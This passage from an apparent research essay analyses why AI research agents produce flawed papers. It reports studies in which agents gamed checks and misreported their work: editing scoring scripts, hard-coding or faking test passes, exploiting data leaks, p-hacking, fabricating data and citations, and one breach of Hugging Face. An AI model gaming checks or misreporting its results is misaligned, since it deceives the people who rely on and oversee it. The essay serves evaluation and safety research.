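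This figure probably overstates the problem. The average paper contributes about 31 results, and Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons. If every report of a method had the same true average and each result had one earlier report to compare with, the test would still find the earlier score significantly better about 2.5 per cent of the time. It would therefore flag more than half of the papers by chance. Ritzert also counted any difference as significant where neither paper gave a standard deviation, and the pipeline may have merged some results from incompatible experiments.

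The size of the shortfalls is better evidence, since many were too large to be noise. In 38.5 per cent of the cases Ritzert measured, the best published score for a method was at least halfway from the paper's score for it to the dataset's record. The problem was less common on a group of datasets with a public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up what a baseline should score.

### Why honest researchers do this

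Most authors know their own method best and keep working on it until it does well, but they stop working on the baseline once it runs. This difference in effort alone can decide which method scores higher. *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023) shows that authors could report any of seven recent models as the best by leaving the others untuned.

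Some unequal comparisons look fair. Several of the papers that Shehzad and colleagues examined gave every method the same embedding size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each user or item. One paper said this was "for a fair comparison". But the best size differs from method to method, so a shared size favours the methods it suits.

The same thing happens with optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Developers of new ones often claim that their optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training a small model up to twice as fast. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the lead shrank to about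 1.1 times for the largest models tested. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another type of model. On two of four tasks, no alternative beat a carefully tuned AdamW.

Authors may also lack the expertise to choose a strong baseline. McGreivy and Hakim say that even specialists with years of experience find it hard to predict which numerical solver will be fastest on a given equation.

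*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), a study of methods for choosing which variables a model should use, reports that reviewers often seem to expect a new method to beat almost all its baselines. It also found that new methods win less often as the number of baselines or datasets grows, so authors take a risk when they add a strong baseline. Many leave strong baselines out. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) looked at 21 papers that dealt with recognizing emotions from physiological signals and included a table of earlier results. Thirteen of them left out at least three published models that had done better.

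Papers also tend to leave out unfavourable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim found good evidence of this in a second group of papers, on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be much slower than standard solvers at this task. Only 5 of 60 such papers mentioned their speed relative to standard solvers in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned it anywhere. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard solvers put the comparison in the abstract. Some authors in the second group may have thought speed was irrelevant, but a reader who looks up speed comparisons will still find mostly favourable ones.

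Weak baselines can be overrepresented in published papers even when every team reports its results honestly. Suppose 200 teams each test a worthless method. Half tune the baseline properly, and half unknowingly leave it one point below the score it would reach with proper tuning. Each team runs both methods once, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and journals publish only leads of more than one point. About 8 of the careful teams and about 50 of the others will publish. Weak baselines then appear in 86 per cent of the published papers but only half of the experiments.

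### Why the rates cannot be set side by side

*Into the Unknown* recorded misreported baseline results in only 15 of 135 submissions, but this doesn't show that agents are more careful than people, because a baseline can be reported accurately and still be weak. Most of the fluid papers, for example, described their solvers truthfully but compared them badly.

The surveys also covered different sets of papers. McGreivy and Hakim counted only published papers that claimed to beat a baseline, where weak baselines should be most common. The agents' benchmark included every submission, even those on problems where a better score was not the goal. Its agents also seldom had to find a baseline themselves.

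The evidence also differs, because auditors could check the agents' papers against complete logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the outputs of the original runs are unavailable in conventional publishing, so nobody knows how often people attach a real number to the wrong experiment. Some errors can be checked in psychology, where readers can recompute many p-values from other numbers in the same paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 p-values that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. If a single wrong number were enough to fail a paper, papers written by people would probably do badly too.

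The surveys show that a weak baseline in an agent's paper is not, by itself, a sign that the agent did worse than a typical researcher. They can't show whether agents or people make fairer comparisons.

### What a matched study would look like

A proper test would randomly assign the same research questions to people and agents, give both groups the same computing limit, and let them choose their own baselines. Both groups would log every run. A separate team would then tune each baseline without knowing who wrote which paper, using as much computing as the author had used on the new method, and measure how much the baseline's score rose. The study would have to include every finished project, because counting only accepted papers would reintroduce the publication filter.

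The amount of work may explain why nobody seems to have done this. The study would need about 80 papers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between weak-baseline rates of 60 and 80 per cent. At the average of 103 hours per project in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's experiment, the human papers alone would take more than 8,000 hours. People who know that someone is logging their runs may also tune their baselines more carefully than usual.

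Building strong simple baselines would take less work if it were automated. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals. On 12 of the tasks, the median baseline matched or beat the deep-learning model introduced in the original paper. The same program could build baselines for papers by agents and by people, which would at least hold both to the same standard.

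### Habits that agents could pick up

Weak comparisons spread from paper to paper. Among the recommender papers that Shehzad and colleagues examined, one closely followed the set-up of an earlier paper, including its small fixed embedding size, and reported mostly identical scores for the baselines they shared. Several teams adopted the poorly tuned AdamW recipe from the 2020 GPT-3 paper for their own comparisons. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues describe how a new method beats weak baselines, then becomes a standard baseline itself and makes the next method look good.

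Language models learn from the same papers, and research agents read more of them while they work. An agent could learn to give all methods one shared setting, or to compare a new network only with other networks, even if it isn't rewarded for a larger margin. It could also learn that papers usually report positive results. In McGreivy and Hakim's random sample of papers on solving equations with machine learning, all 232 abstracts that mentioned a positive or negative result mentioned at least one positive result.

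Training on published code may also lead models to neglect baselines. The five recommender papers whose methods Shehzad and colleagues could run all came with code for the new method, but none came with code for its baselines or for tuning. A model trained on such repositories would get many examples of how to build a new method and very few of how to implement and tune baselines for a fair comparison.

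## Which flaws come from lack of skill and which from optimization

An agent may leave a baseline untuned because it doesn't know how to tune it, because it has found that a weak baseline makes its own result look better, or because it is copying what most papers do. The finished paper looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A more skilled model would fix the first problem but might make the second worse. The third might disappear after a one-sentence instruction to tune the baseline.

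### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Capability limit | Optimization pressure | Imitation of the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do errors favour the agent's own method? | No, they go either way | Yes | Yes, because published comparisons lean that way |
| Do transcripts show awareness of a problem? | No | Sometimes, though a search program can do the selecting without it | No, the agent treats the practice as normal |
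| Does a clear instruction or disclosure rule remove the flaw? | Only if it supplies missing knowledge | Sometimes, especially if it changes what counts as success | Usually |
| Does the flaw grow with the reward for a good score? | No | Yes | No |

If an instruction removes a flaw, that is strong evidence that the agent had the skill all along. If the flaw remains, the cause could still be lack of skill, optimization pressure or imitation. Only the reward test separates optimization pressure from imitation, and researchers have hardly used it on whole papers. For example, in the society of 936 agents, negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, but nobody ran the same agents under ordinary incentives for comparison.

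Errors that hurt the agent's own paper are good evidence of a capability limit. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied ignored explicit rules on paper length, how long to explore and how often to get reviews. Both final papers broke the formal submission requirements, which had no benefit. The same agents had dropped their marketable claims when the evidence went against them, so a general drive to look good is a poor explanation for their behaviour.

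### Search, filtering and training

Optimization can act at three points, and only one of them changes the model itself.

Search within a run keeps whichever version of the code scores highest, so it can inflate results even if the model has no tendency to favor flattering ones. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes programs for graphics processors and improves them over many rounds. The company claimed large speed-ups over the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, but outside programmers re-tested some of the programs and could not reproduce the gains. The search had found a weakness in the code that checked the programs, so some of them passed without doing the calculation properly. Skipping work made these programs very fast, so the search kept them. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem and revised its claims.

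Choosing which finished papers to submit can favor inflated results even if the agent that wrote them has no bias. Suppose an agent writes three papers on a worthless idea, and each contains one careless error that is equally likely to raise or lower the reported margin by a point. If the developer submits the paper with the largest margin, that paper will overstate the new method's performance seven times out of eight, because it does so unless all three errors lowered the margin. The developers of the second AI Scientist filtered in a similar way when they submitted the best manuscript from each batch.

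Training changes what the model tends to do, even when it gets a single attempt and nobody filters the output. It is also the hardest of these causes to study from outside, since a clean test needs the same model before and after that training. Comparing one company's older and newer models doesn't isolate the effect of training, because skill changes too. A partial test is to give an agent one attempt at each experiment and publish everything it writes. If the errors still tend to benefit its own method, the cause must be training, imitation or uneven checking, rather than search or filtering.

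### A sign test for errors

Suppose an auditor finds ten careless errors in an agent's comparisons and notes whether each one raised or lowered the reported margin. If either direction were equally likely, the number of flattering errors would behave like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. There are ten ways to get exactly nine heads and one way to get ten:

probability of 9 or more out of 10 = (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

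Nine flattering errors out of ten are hard to explain as random slips. Eight would be much weaker evidence against chance, because eight or more would occur 5.5 per cent of the time if each error were independent and equally likely to flatter or hurt the result.

The auditor has to look equally hard for errors that favour the agent's method and errors that hurt it, which is difficult because people tend to be more suspicious of results that look too good. A single bug that affects six numbers counts as one error. The test often misses bias in small samples. If 80 per cent of an agent's errors favour its own method, a sample of ten errors will contain nine or more that do so only 38 per cent of the time. With 30 errors and about the same standard of evidence, the test would detect that bias 87 per cent of the time.

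Nobody seems to have published a count of how often research agents' errors favour their own papers. The 47 misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found would be a good place to start, because their labels are public. The labels give the type of mix-up but not whether it helped the paper. If all 47 errors were independent and each was equally likely to help or hurt the paper, 32 or more would help it about 1 per cent of the time. The errors are not fully independent, because several can come from the same paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think the pattern looks like reporting that has become disconnected from the records, much like the mostly inadvertent errors in human papers. That is plausible, and counting how many of the errors helped the paper would test it.

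### One-sided errors without a motive

Even a lopsided count of errors does not prove that the agent meant to mislead. Suppose it makes 20 accidental errors in 100 comparisons, ten in each direction. It checks its code only when a result is disappointing, so it finds and fixes nine of the ten unflattering errors and none of the flattering ones. Under the sign test, a split at least as lopsided as the remaining ten to one would occur by chance only 0.6 per cent of the time, yet every error was accidental and every correction made the paper more accurate.

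The general rule is:

flattering share of the remaining errors = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

Suppose an agent makes equally many flattering and unflattering errors, and catches a share a of the flattering ones and a share b of the unflattering ones. If a is 0 and b is 0.9, flattering errors make up 1 / 1.1, or 91 per cent, of the errors that remain. If a and b are equal, they make up half, however careless the agent is. An agent that never checks anything leaves more errors uncorrected, but its comparisons are less biased than those of an agent that checks only disappointing results.

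People do this too. A researcher whose new method loses to the baseline will naturally suspect a bug, and will often be right. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) models a similar habit, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another, stops at the first significant result, and after each failure either publishes the negative result or carries on. If the data contain no effect and the researcher has ten independent analyses to try, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, then always carrying on will lead to a false positive 40 per cent of the time, even though each analysis is sound. If there is instead a 50 per cent chance after each failure that the researcher stops and publishes the negative result, the figure falls to 9.5 per cent. The loop in Jr. AI Scientist always carried on after a failure and stopped as soon as a version beat the baseline.

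An experimenter could distinguish careless checking from a preference for flattering errors by planting bugs in an agent's code, half of them raising the new method's score and half lowering it. An agent that checks its code only after disappointing results would miss the bugs that raise the score. If its transcript shows that it found one of these bugs and left it in, carelessness alone doesn't explain why the bug remained.

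#### Agents that test other people's claims but not their own

In the closest existing experiment, Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to find a way to distinguish two particles, muons and electrons, by when their light reaches a sensor in a simulated block of ice. One good measure is the share of light that arrives within about a nanosecond of the first flash. This share is higher for muons.

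In one version of the task, the instructions included a false claim that electrons have the higher share of early light. All five agents computed this share and said the claim was wrong. One of them then picked a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and defended it by saying that light from muons is spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73.

Five other agents got only the question and had to find a measure themselves. Three of them calculated the share of light in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own time span. At 10 metres this gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents explained that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. A fixed window of one nanosecond reverses the order for the same events, giving 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. Electron events contain more light, so a few late arrivals stretch the time span, and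 most of the light then falls in its first quarter. None of the three agents ran the calculation that would have revealed this.

In all, Eulig found results that looked right but came with explanations that the agent's data contradicted, or that went beyond what it had tested, in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two older Gemini models. The instructions required agents to compute the measure that refuted the planted claim but didn't require them to test their own explanations, so these results don't establish that agents go easy on their own claims. Nobody scored the results during the runs, so a search had little to optimize. The most likely cause seems to be a lack of expertise combined with one-sided checking.

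The agents did much better when they were given more guidance. All five that received the correct formula applied it properly and pointed out where the data were insufficient. Five Opus runs with a five-step procedure that required the agent to challenge its conclusions had no such errors, but each of the two Gemini runs with that procedure had one. The samples are very small, and Eulig classified all the runs alone.

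### Giving agents an opportunity

A more direct way to study optimization pressure is to leave a shortcut open and see who takes it.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents three ordinary machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, and classifying images and the sentiment of sentences. The agents could edit every file, including the script that calculated the score. They had instructions to improve the score and no instruction to cheat. In half of the runs, the agent changed the scoring script. In none of them did it read the held-out test data during training, though it could have. When the experimenters calculated the score with a protected copy of the script, no tampering succeeded, but runs took 25 to 31 per cent longer.

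The remedy is more convincing than the 50 per cent rate of attempts. Both models were old and small, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt. A weak model may edit such a file without understanding much of what it does. The rate was also the same for both models, and each ran equally often in two agent set-ups. One set-up may have edited the script nearly every time and the other almost never, in which case the rate reflects the set-ups more than the models. Still, reported scores exceeded the true ones when the script could be edited, so the edits were not harmless.

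#### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the automatic tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. A program that follows the description must fail, so passing always requires cheating. A research agent with a worthless idea is in much the same position, since an accurate paper would have to say that the method doesn't work.

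On tasks drawn from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of cases when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and in 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it cheated in only 2.9 per cent. Some methods of cheating took skill, such as returning an object programmed to count as equal to anything, or having the program count how often it had run and change its answer accordingly. Models don't write such code by accident, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for the cheating itself.

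Zhong and colleagues also changed the conditions:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |
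| Several attempts with feedback instead of one, software projects | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The loosest instructions for the puzzles told the model to pass all the tests, and the strictest told it to stop and report any faulty test, so part of the drop in cheating from 92 to 1 per cent came from removing a conflicting order. The effect of the option to stop is more interesting, because GPT-5 still cheated in about half of the software tasks under the strict instructions alone. When it was also given an acceptable way to finish without passing, it mostly took it, though the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The equivalent for research agents is permission to hand in a paper with no positive result.

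Feedback is the closest the experiment comes to varying the amount of search, and it raised the cheating rate by only five points. The models date from 2025, and a unit test gives a much clearer signal than a baseline comparison does.

#### Optional shortcuts in data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to machine-learning research. Its agents built models that predict a value from a table of numbers, and they could check the score as often as they liked. In one task, the same sources, such as users or devices, appeared in both the training and the test data, so the agent could partly look up the answer instead of predicting it. In another, each test example had near-copies in the training data. Exploiting either overlap raises the visible score but fails on a hidden test with new sources. The agents did not have to cheat, because an honest method was also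 available.

Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took a shortcut in 57 per cent of runs. A rule warning against exactly these kinds of leak lowered the rate from 60 to 54 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. Asking agents to judge each experiment's validity as they logged it made no difference.

The rate without the rule is open to dispute because the instructions asked for the lowest error on the visible test and didn't forbid looking up repeated sources in the training data. Their sample log even listed "try target mean by group", which is essentially that lookup, as an example experiment, so a person might reasonably have thought it was allowed. The 54 per cent under the explicit rule is much better evidence that the score influenced the outcome more than the instruction did.

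A third task had labels set by coin flips, so no method could truly beat 50 per cent accuracy. The judges counted only 16 per cent of runs as cheating. But agents often broke the instructions by using the test labels to compare candidate models, and the judges did not count this as cheating if the final model had not benefited.

In small preliminary trials on a different task, Prasad and colleagues also told agents that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration, or set targets that the agents could not reach. None of these runs produced clear cheating. The trials were too few to rule out an effect, but they suggest that an easy opportunity to cheat matters more than verbal pressure. The main experiment suggests the same. Cheating fell from 71 per cent with 100 rows of data to 48 per cent with 100,000, perhaps because a larger dataset makes the honest method work better.

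### Asking for a particular result

Other experiments apply pressure through the wording of the request. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model summaries of four imaginary studies and asked it to interpret them. One study had a real effect, one had an apparent effect with another explanation, one had a solid negative result, and one had too little data to tell. The request came in four versions, which were neutral, stressed honesty, demanded brutal criticism, or told the model to build the strongest case for a meaningful finding. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

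Only 5 of the 480 answers presented a result more favourably than the data allowed, although the last request should have produced false discoveries if the model simply gave people what they asked for. In response to the harsh request, the model wrongly cast doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 answers. The request for a positive case led to a factual error in all 30 answers about the study with too little data. In most of these, the model unexpectedly declared a clean negative result when it should have said that the data were inconclusive.

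The model in this experiment had only a fixed summary and could not run another analysis, but agents with access to data can. Balani and Panda describe an earlier experiment, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (Asher et al., 2026), which tested the two coding agents on four published political-science datasets that showed little or no effect. Both agents refused a direct request for significant results and called it misconduct. When the prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried many analyses and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the study design left more choices open.

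Lack of skill does not explain this result well, because the agents recognized the practice when the prompt named it. They had apparently learned to refuse requests that name the practice without learning to avoid the harmful practice itself.

Pressure on an agent doesn't always change its estimates. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 analysed whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Telling them what the researcher believed changed their methods but not their average estimates or final verdicts. The paper concludes that prompts bias how agents describe a result more than what they estimate.

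#### Sound analyses, biased selection

After their agents found significant effects in simulated data that had none, Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with real data from three economics experiments. They shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, or added a treatment that never took place, so any effect would be due to chance. With nearly the same prompt as before, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding on 97 per cent of 102 datasets. They then re-ran the agent on subsamples of the data. It chose the same analysis again in 20 per cent of the subsamples where that analysis looked at least as significant as it had the first time, and in fewer than 1 per cent of the others.

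They also took programs the agents had written for a version of the simulated task with a real effect and ran them on new datasets without one. The programs gave false positives only 4 to 6 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from a correct test. So the agents could write a valid analysis, and the false findings came from choosing which analysis to report after seeing the results.

Lack of skill still played a part. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but the correction did not work because they had chosen that set of analyses after looking at the data. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that looking at the data and then revising the analysis is enough to cause the bias, even without a deliberate search.

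### What transcripts add

A transcript can sometimes show whether an agent was aware of a flaw. In InnovationEval, for example, the agents wrote that repeated runs would falsely raise their scores. Clear statements like this are rare, and counts of "awareness" can include weaker evidence. Prasad and colleagues had a language model look for awareness in runs where both judges had found cheating. Six of the seven agents showed it in 88 to 100 per cent of these runs, but the count included runs where the agent only named the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78 per cent of its runs and questioned whether it was valid in 1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its validity in 35 per cent and submitted the solution anyway.

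DeepSeek's transcripts are consistent with an agent that treats a high score as the whole task, while Sonnet's are closer to what people usually mean by cheating. Most judges would put both in the same category.

A reasonable decision can also be mistaken for a motivated one. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) presents an agent's analysis of 84 nut-cracking observations as a case of shopping for a favourable model. One model showed a difference between males and females, another showed no significant effects, and the agent concluded "Yes". But the agent gave a sound technical reason for preferring the first model, that the counts varied too much for a simpler one, and it disclosed the other model's result. The transcript alone can't show whether the agent would have accepted the same reason if the results had been reversed. Finding out would take a rerun with altered data, like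 those of Gunsilius and colleagues.

### Sorting the flaws

Selecting the best run has the strongest evidence for a single cause, because in two sets of experiments the agents' choices changed when only the results were changed. Zyskind's comparison with and without the key paper suggests that mistaken claims of novelty come mostly from a failed search. Imitation may explain the boastful wording of some drafts, but not why the agent overlooked the earlier work.

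Misattributed numbers look like poor record-keeping, because most of them probably came from real results and an agent that wanted to deceive could have invented better ones. The case that they come from a lack of skill would be stronger if somebody had counted how many made the paper look better.

| Flaw | Likeliest cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline not re-run | Capability limit: the agent follows a standard instruction after changing the test, as in the e-fold case | Weak to moderate: evaluators traced one case through the code and found no sign of a search for good results |
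| Poorly tuned baseline | Imitation, made worse by search that spends its budget on the new method | Weak: human papers and published code show the same habit, but no experiment has separated the causes |
| Misattributed number | Capability limit: the agent loses track of which run produced which result | Moderate: most of the numbers exist in the files, but nobody has counted which way the errors fall |
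| Best run reported | Optimization pressure, mainly search within a run | Strong: changing the results changes what agents select, and some transcripts show awareness |
| Known idea presented as new | Capability limit: the literature search misses the earlier work | Moderate to strong: supplying the missing paper corrects nearly all the verdicts, though in a test with published questions instead of agents' own ideas |

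Poorly tuned baselines affect the reported margin more than the other flaws do, and the evidence about their cause is the weakest. An experiment could settle much of the question by giving the same agent the same idea and computing budget under three sets of instructions. The first group of runs would get the usual request for a paper. The second would also have to tune both methods equally and log the trials. The third would get the usual request, but its score would depend on how close its baseline came to the best result a separate team could achieve with that baseline. If baselines improved equally in the second and third groups, imitation would be the most likely cause. If they improved only in the third, that would point to optimization pressure. If they improved in neither, the agent probably cannot tune a baseline well.

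## What stronger models and stronger training are likely to change

Each explanation for the flaws in agents' papers leads to a different forecast. Flaws caused by a lack of skill should become less common as models improve, because better agents should lose track of fewer runs, find more of the earlier literature and reimplement competing methods correctly.

Stronger models and training may not reduce the flaws caused by optimization pressure. If training rewards the reported margin over baselines, or a reviewer's score that rises with that margin, these flaws will probably persist or grow, and shift to whatever the grader doesn't check. Habits copied from human papers will probably last until those papers change or someone tells the agent to do otherwise.

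Better agents also run more experiments, which increases selection bias even if their habits stay the same. In the first section's example, the best of 20 worthless variants beat the baseline by 0.93 points on average. The best of 200 would beat it by about 1.37 points.

### A model of divided effort

Imagine an agent with a fixed amount of effort. It can improve its own method, or it can weaken the comparison, for instance by looking for a test on which the baseline does badly. Its reward is the reported margin, which counts both equally. If each activity has diminishing returns, a simple formula for the margin is:

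reported margin = g × √(1 − w) + b × √w

Here w is the share of effort that goes into weakening the comparison. The true gain would be g points if the agent spent everything on its method, and the baseline shortfall would be b points if it spent everything on weakening the comparison. The margin is largest when a little more effort would add the same amount in either use, which happens at:

w = b² / (g² + b²)

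| Agent | g | b | Effort spent on weakening the comparison | True gain | Baseline shortfall | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Better at research only | 4 | 2 | 20% | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Better at both | 4 | 4 | 50% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Better at both, but the reward leaves out half the shortfall | 4 | 4 | 20% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

An agent that gets better only at research inflates its results less, because honest work now yields more. If it gets better at everything, including inflating results, its true gain and its inflation both double, so half of its reported margin is still false.

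In the same model, correcting one flaw can make another worse. If the agent can also rerun its method and keep the luckiest result, and each of its three options is worth 4 points at full effort, it splits its effort equally and each option adds 2.3 points. If the grader then removes the whole baseline shortfall from the reward, the agent divides its effort between real improvement and reruns, which add 2.8 points each. The check has worked, because the true gain is higher and total inflation has fallen from 4.6 points to 2.8. But inflation from lucky reruns has risen, and an evaluator who looks only at baselines will think the problem is solved. InnovationEval may be a real example, since the task supplied a strong baseline and the agents that Owen and Bye tested inflated their scores with reruns.

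The model is too optimistic in one respect, because weakening a baseline often takes no extra effort, and leaving it untuned even saves some. The model is also too pessimistic in that it rests on the assumptions that training finds the split of effort that earns the most reward and that the agent has learned no aversion to misrepresenting its work.

### The trend in the October 2026 audit

*Into the Unknown* is the best place to look for a trend, because nine agents worked on the same 15 problems. Of the six proprietary agents, only Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 misreported baseline results. This apparent progress rests on three papers. If three failures were distributed at random among the 90 papers by these six agents, all three would be in papers by Opus 4.8, Opus 5 or Fable 5 about 12 per cent of the time.

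The counts of papers with misleading comparisons or conclusions are better evidence. Those three agents had nine such papers and the other three had none. If the papers are independent, chance would produce that split about once in 800 times.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Scientific items passed | Papers that missed the scientists' targets, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 9 |
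| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 9 |

In *Into the Unknown*, honest reporting did not consistently rise with scientific skill. Across the three Opus models, the share of scientific items passed rose steadily, but the share of integrity items passed fell slightly before jumping to 90 per cent. Astra's papers missed the scientists' targets as often as Opus 4.8's did, but Astra reported its work far more accurately.

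Baselines improved less than reporting did between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The number of papers that did not meet the requirements for reproducing the original baseline fell from nine to eight, while the number that did not match their code fell from 12 to five.

### Has reward hacking risen or fallen?

Developers now train most leading models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In programming, the grader is often a set of automated tests, so a model can earn the reward by passing the tests without solving the task.

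In May 2025 Anthropic reported a large drop in one such trick, hard-coding, where a program simply outputs the answers the tests expect. The average decrease from Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 67 per cent for Opus 4 and 69 per cent for Sonnet 4, according to the passage quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*.

Anthropic has since tested its models on programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, with and without an instruction not to cheat. Two summaries of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, give these rates of attempted cheating:

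| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The figures for Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking* and those for Opus 4.7 from All Things How. All the rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit a test with 40 attempts. If so, Mythos Preview's lower rate without the instruction is a difference of only three attempts and means little. The change in the last column is more convincing. The newer models are about as likely to cheat by default, but they respond much better to being told not to.

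On impossible tasks that involve using a graphical interface, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3 per cent of the time without the instruction and 3.8 per cent with it. The instruction did not help with Opus 4.6, which cheated 24.0 per cent of the time without it and 31.6 per cent with it. *Reward Hacking* also reports that Anthropic observed Mythos Preview fabricating input data and citing sources it had not consulted, both of which would be serious faults in a research paper.

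METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found cheating in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). On tasks where agents could not simply push up a score, they overclaimed and found reasons for doing an easier version.

In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested in the same software. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, so METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. METR normally estimates the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating attempts. Someone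 who did not look for cheating could have overestimated the model's ability more than 20-fold.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites several reports that cheating has also become more elaborate, with exploits taking more steps and models reasoning explicitly about how to fool the grader.

Reward hacking has fallen on some familiar tests but remains common on long, difficult tasks. This would make sense if developers train against the forms of cheating they know about, but longer tasks also give a model more chances to cheat. If 16 per cent of eight-hour tasks involve cheating and the hourly risk is constant, 58 per cent of 40-hour tasks would involve it, even with the same model. None of these figures isolates the effect of training, and nobody seems to have published a comparison that does so for agents that write papers.

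### Why the cleanest agents in the audit did better

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most puzzling case because METR caught it cheating at a record rate, but it misreported no baselines and made no misleading comparisons in the audit. A general tendency to be honest or dishonest can't explain both results.

The two settings created different incentives. METR's software tasks have hidden solutions and automatic tests that an agent can exploit. The scientists' problems had no score for the agent to track, and the task description stated rules of conduct, including that every number must be traceable to a log. All nine agents received those rules, so receiving them cannot by itself explain why some did better, but it could if newer models follow stated rules more closely, as they seem to on Anthropic's impossible tasks. In that case, the same agents might be much less careful for a user who just asks for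 a paper.

Better skill probably explains part of the improvement. Keeping track of which run produced which number takes organization, and some of the older agents' failures seem to come from poor record-keeping. The pattern across the Opus models suggests that skill alone was not enough, though with 15 papers per agent, the small drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could be noise.

Training for honesty could plausibly help too. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model its most aligned and describes a new test based on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But OpenAI is describing its own product, and passing a test about staying within limits doesn't show that a model will tune a baseline fairly.

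Astra graded the papers and came first, so biased grading is the easiest explanation to suspect. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more so. The company K-Dense used GPT-5.6 Sol as both judge and contestant in a test of 1,602 runs, and says the conflict of interest affected the scores.

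But favouritism towards OpenAI would not explain the clean record of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, or why the Anthropic judge that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried also ranked OpenAI's agents first. A shared blind spot is harder to rule out. If Astra misses a certain kind of unfair comparison while writing, it may also miss it while grading.

Obedience to stated rules fits the evidence best, because it can explain Sol's two results and matches the trend on impossible tasks. Repeating the audit without the rules of conduct would test this explanation.

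### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Some flaws persist in the newest models even where no grader rewards them. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff regularly do and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports average first-round scores of 65 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on a scale where 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task.

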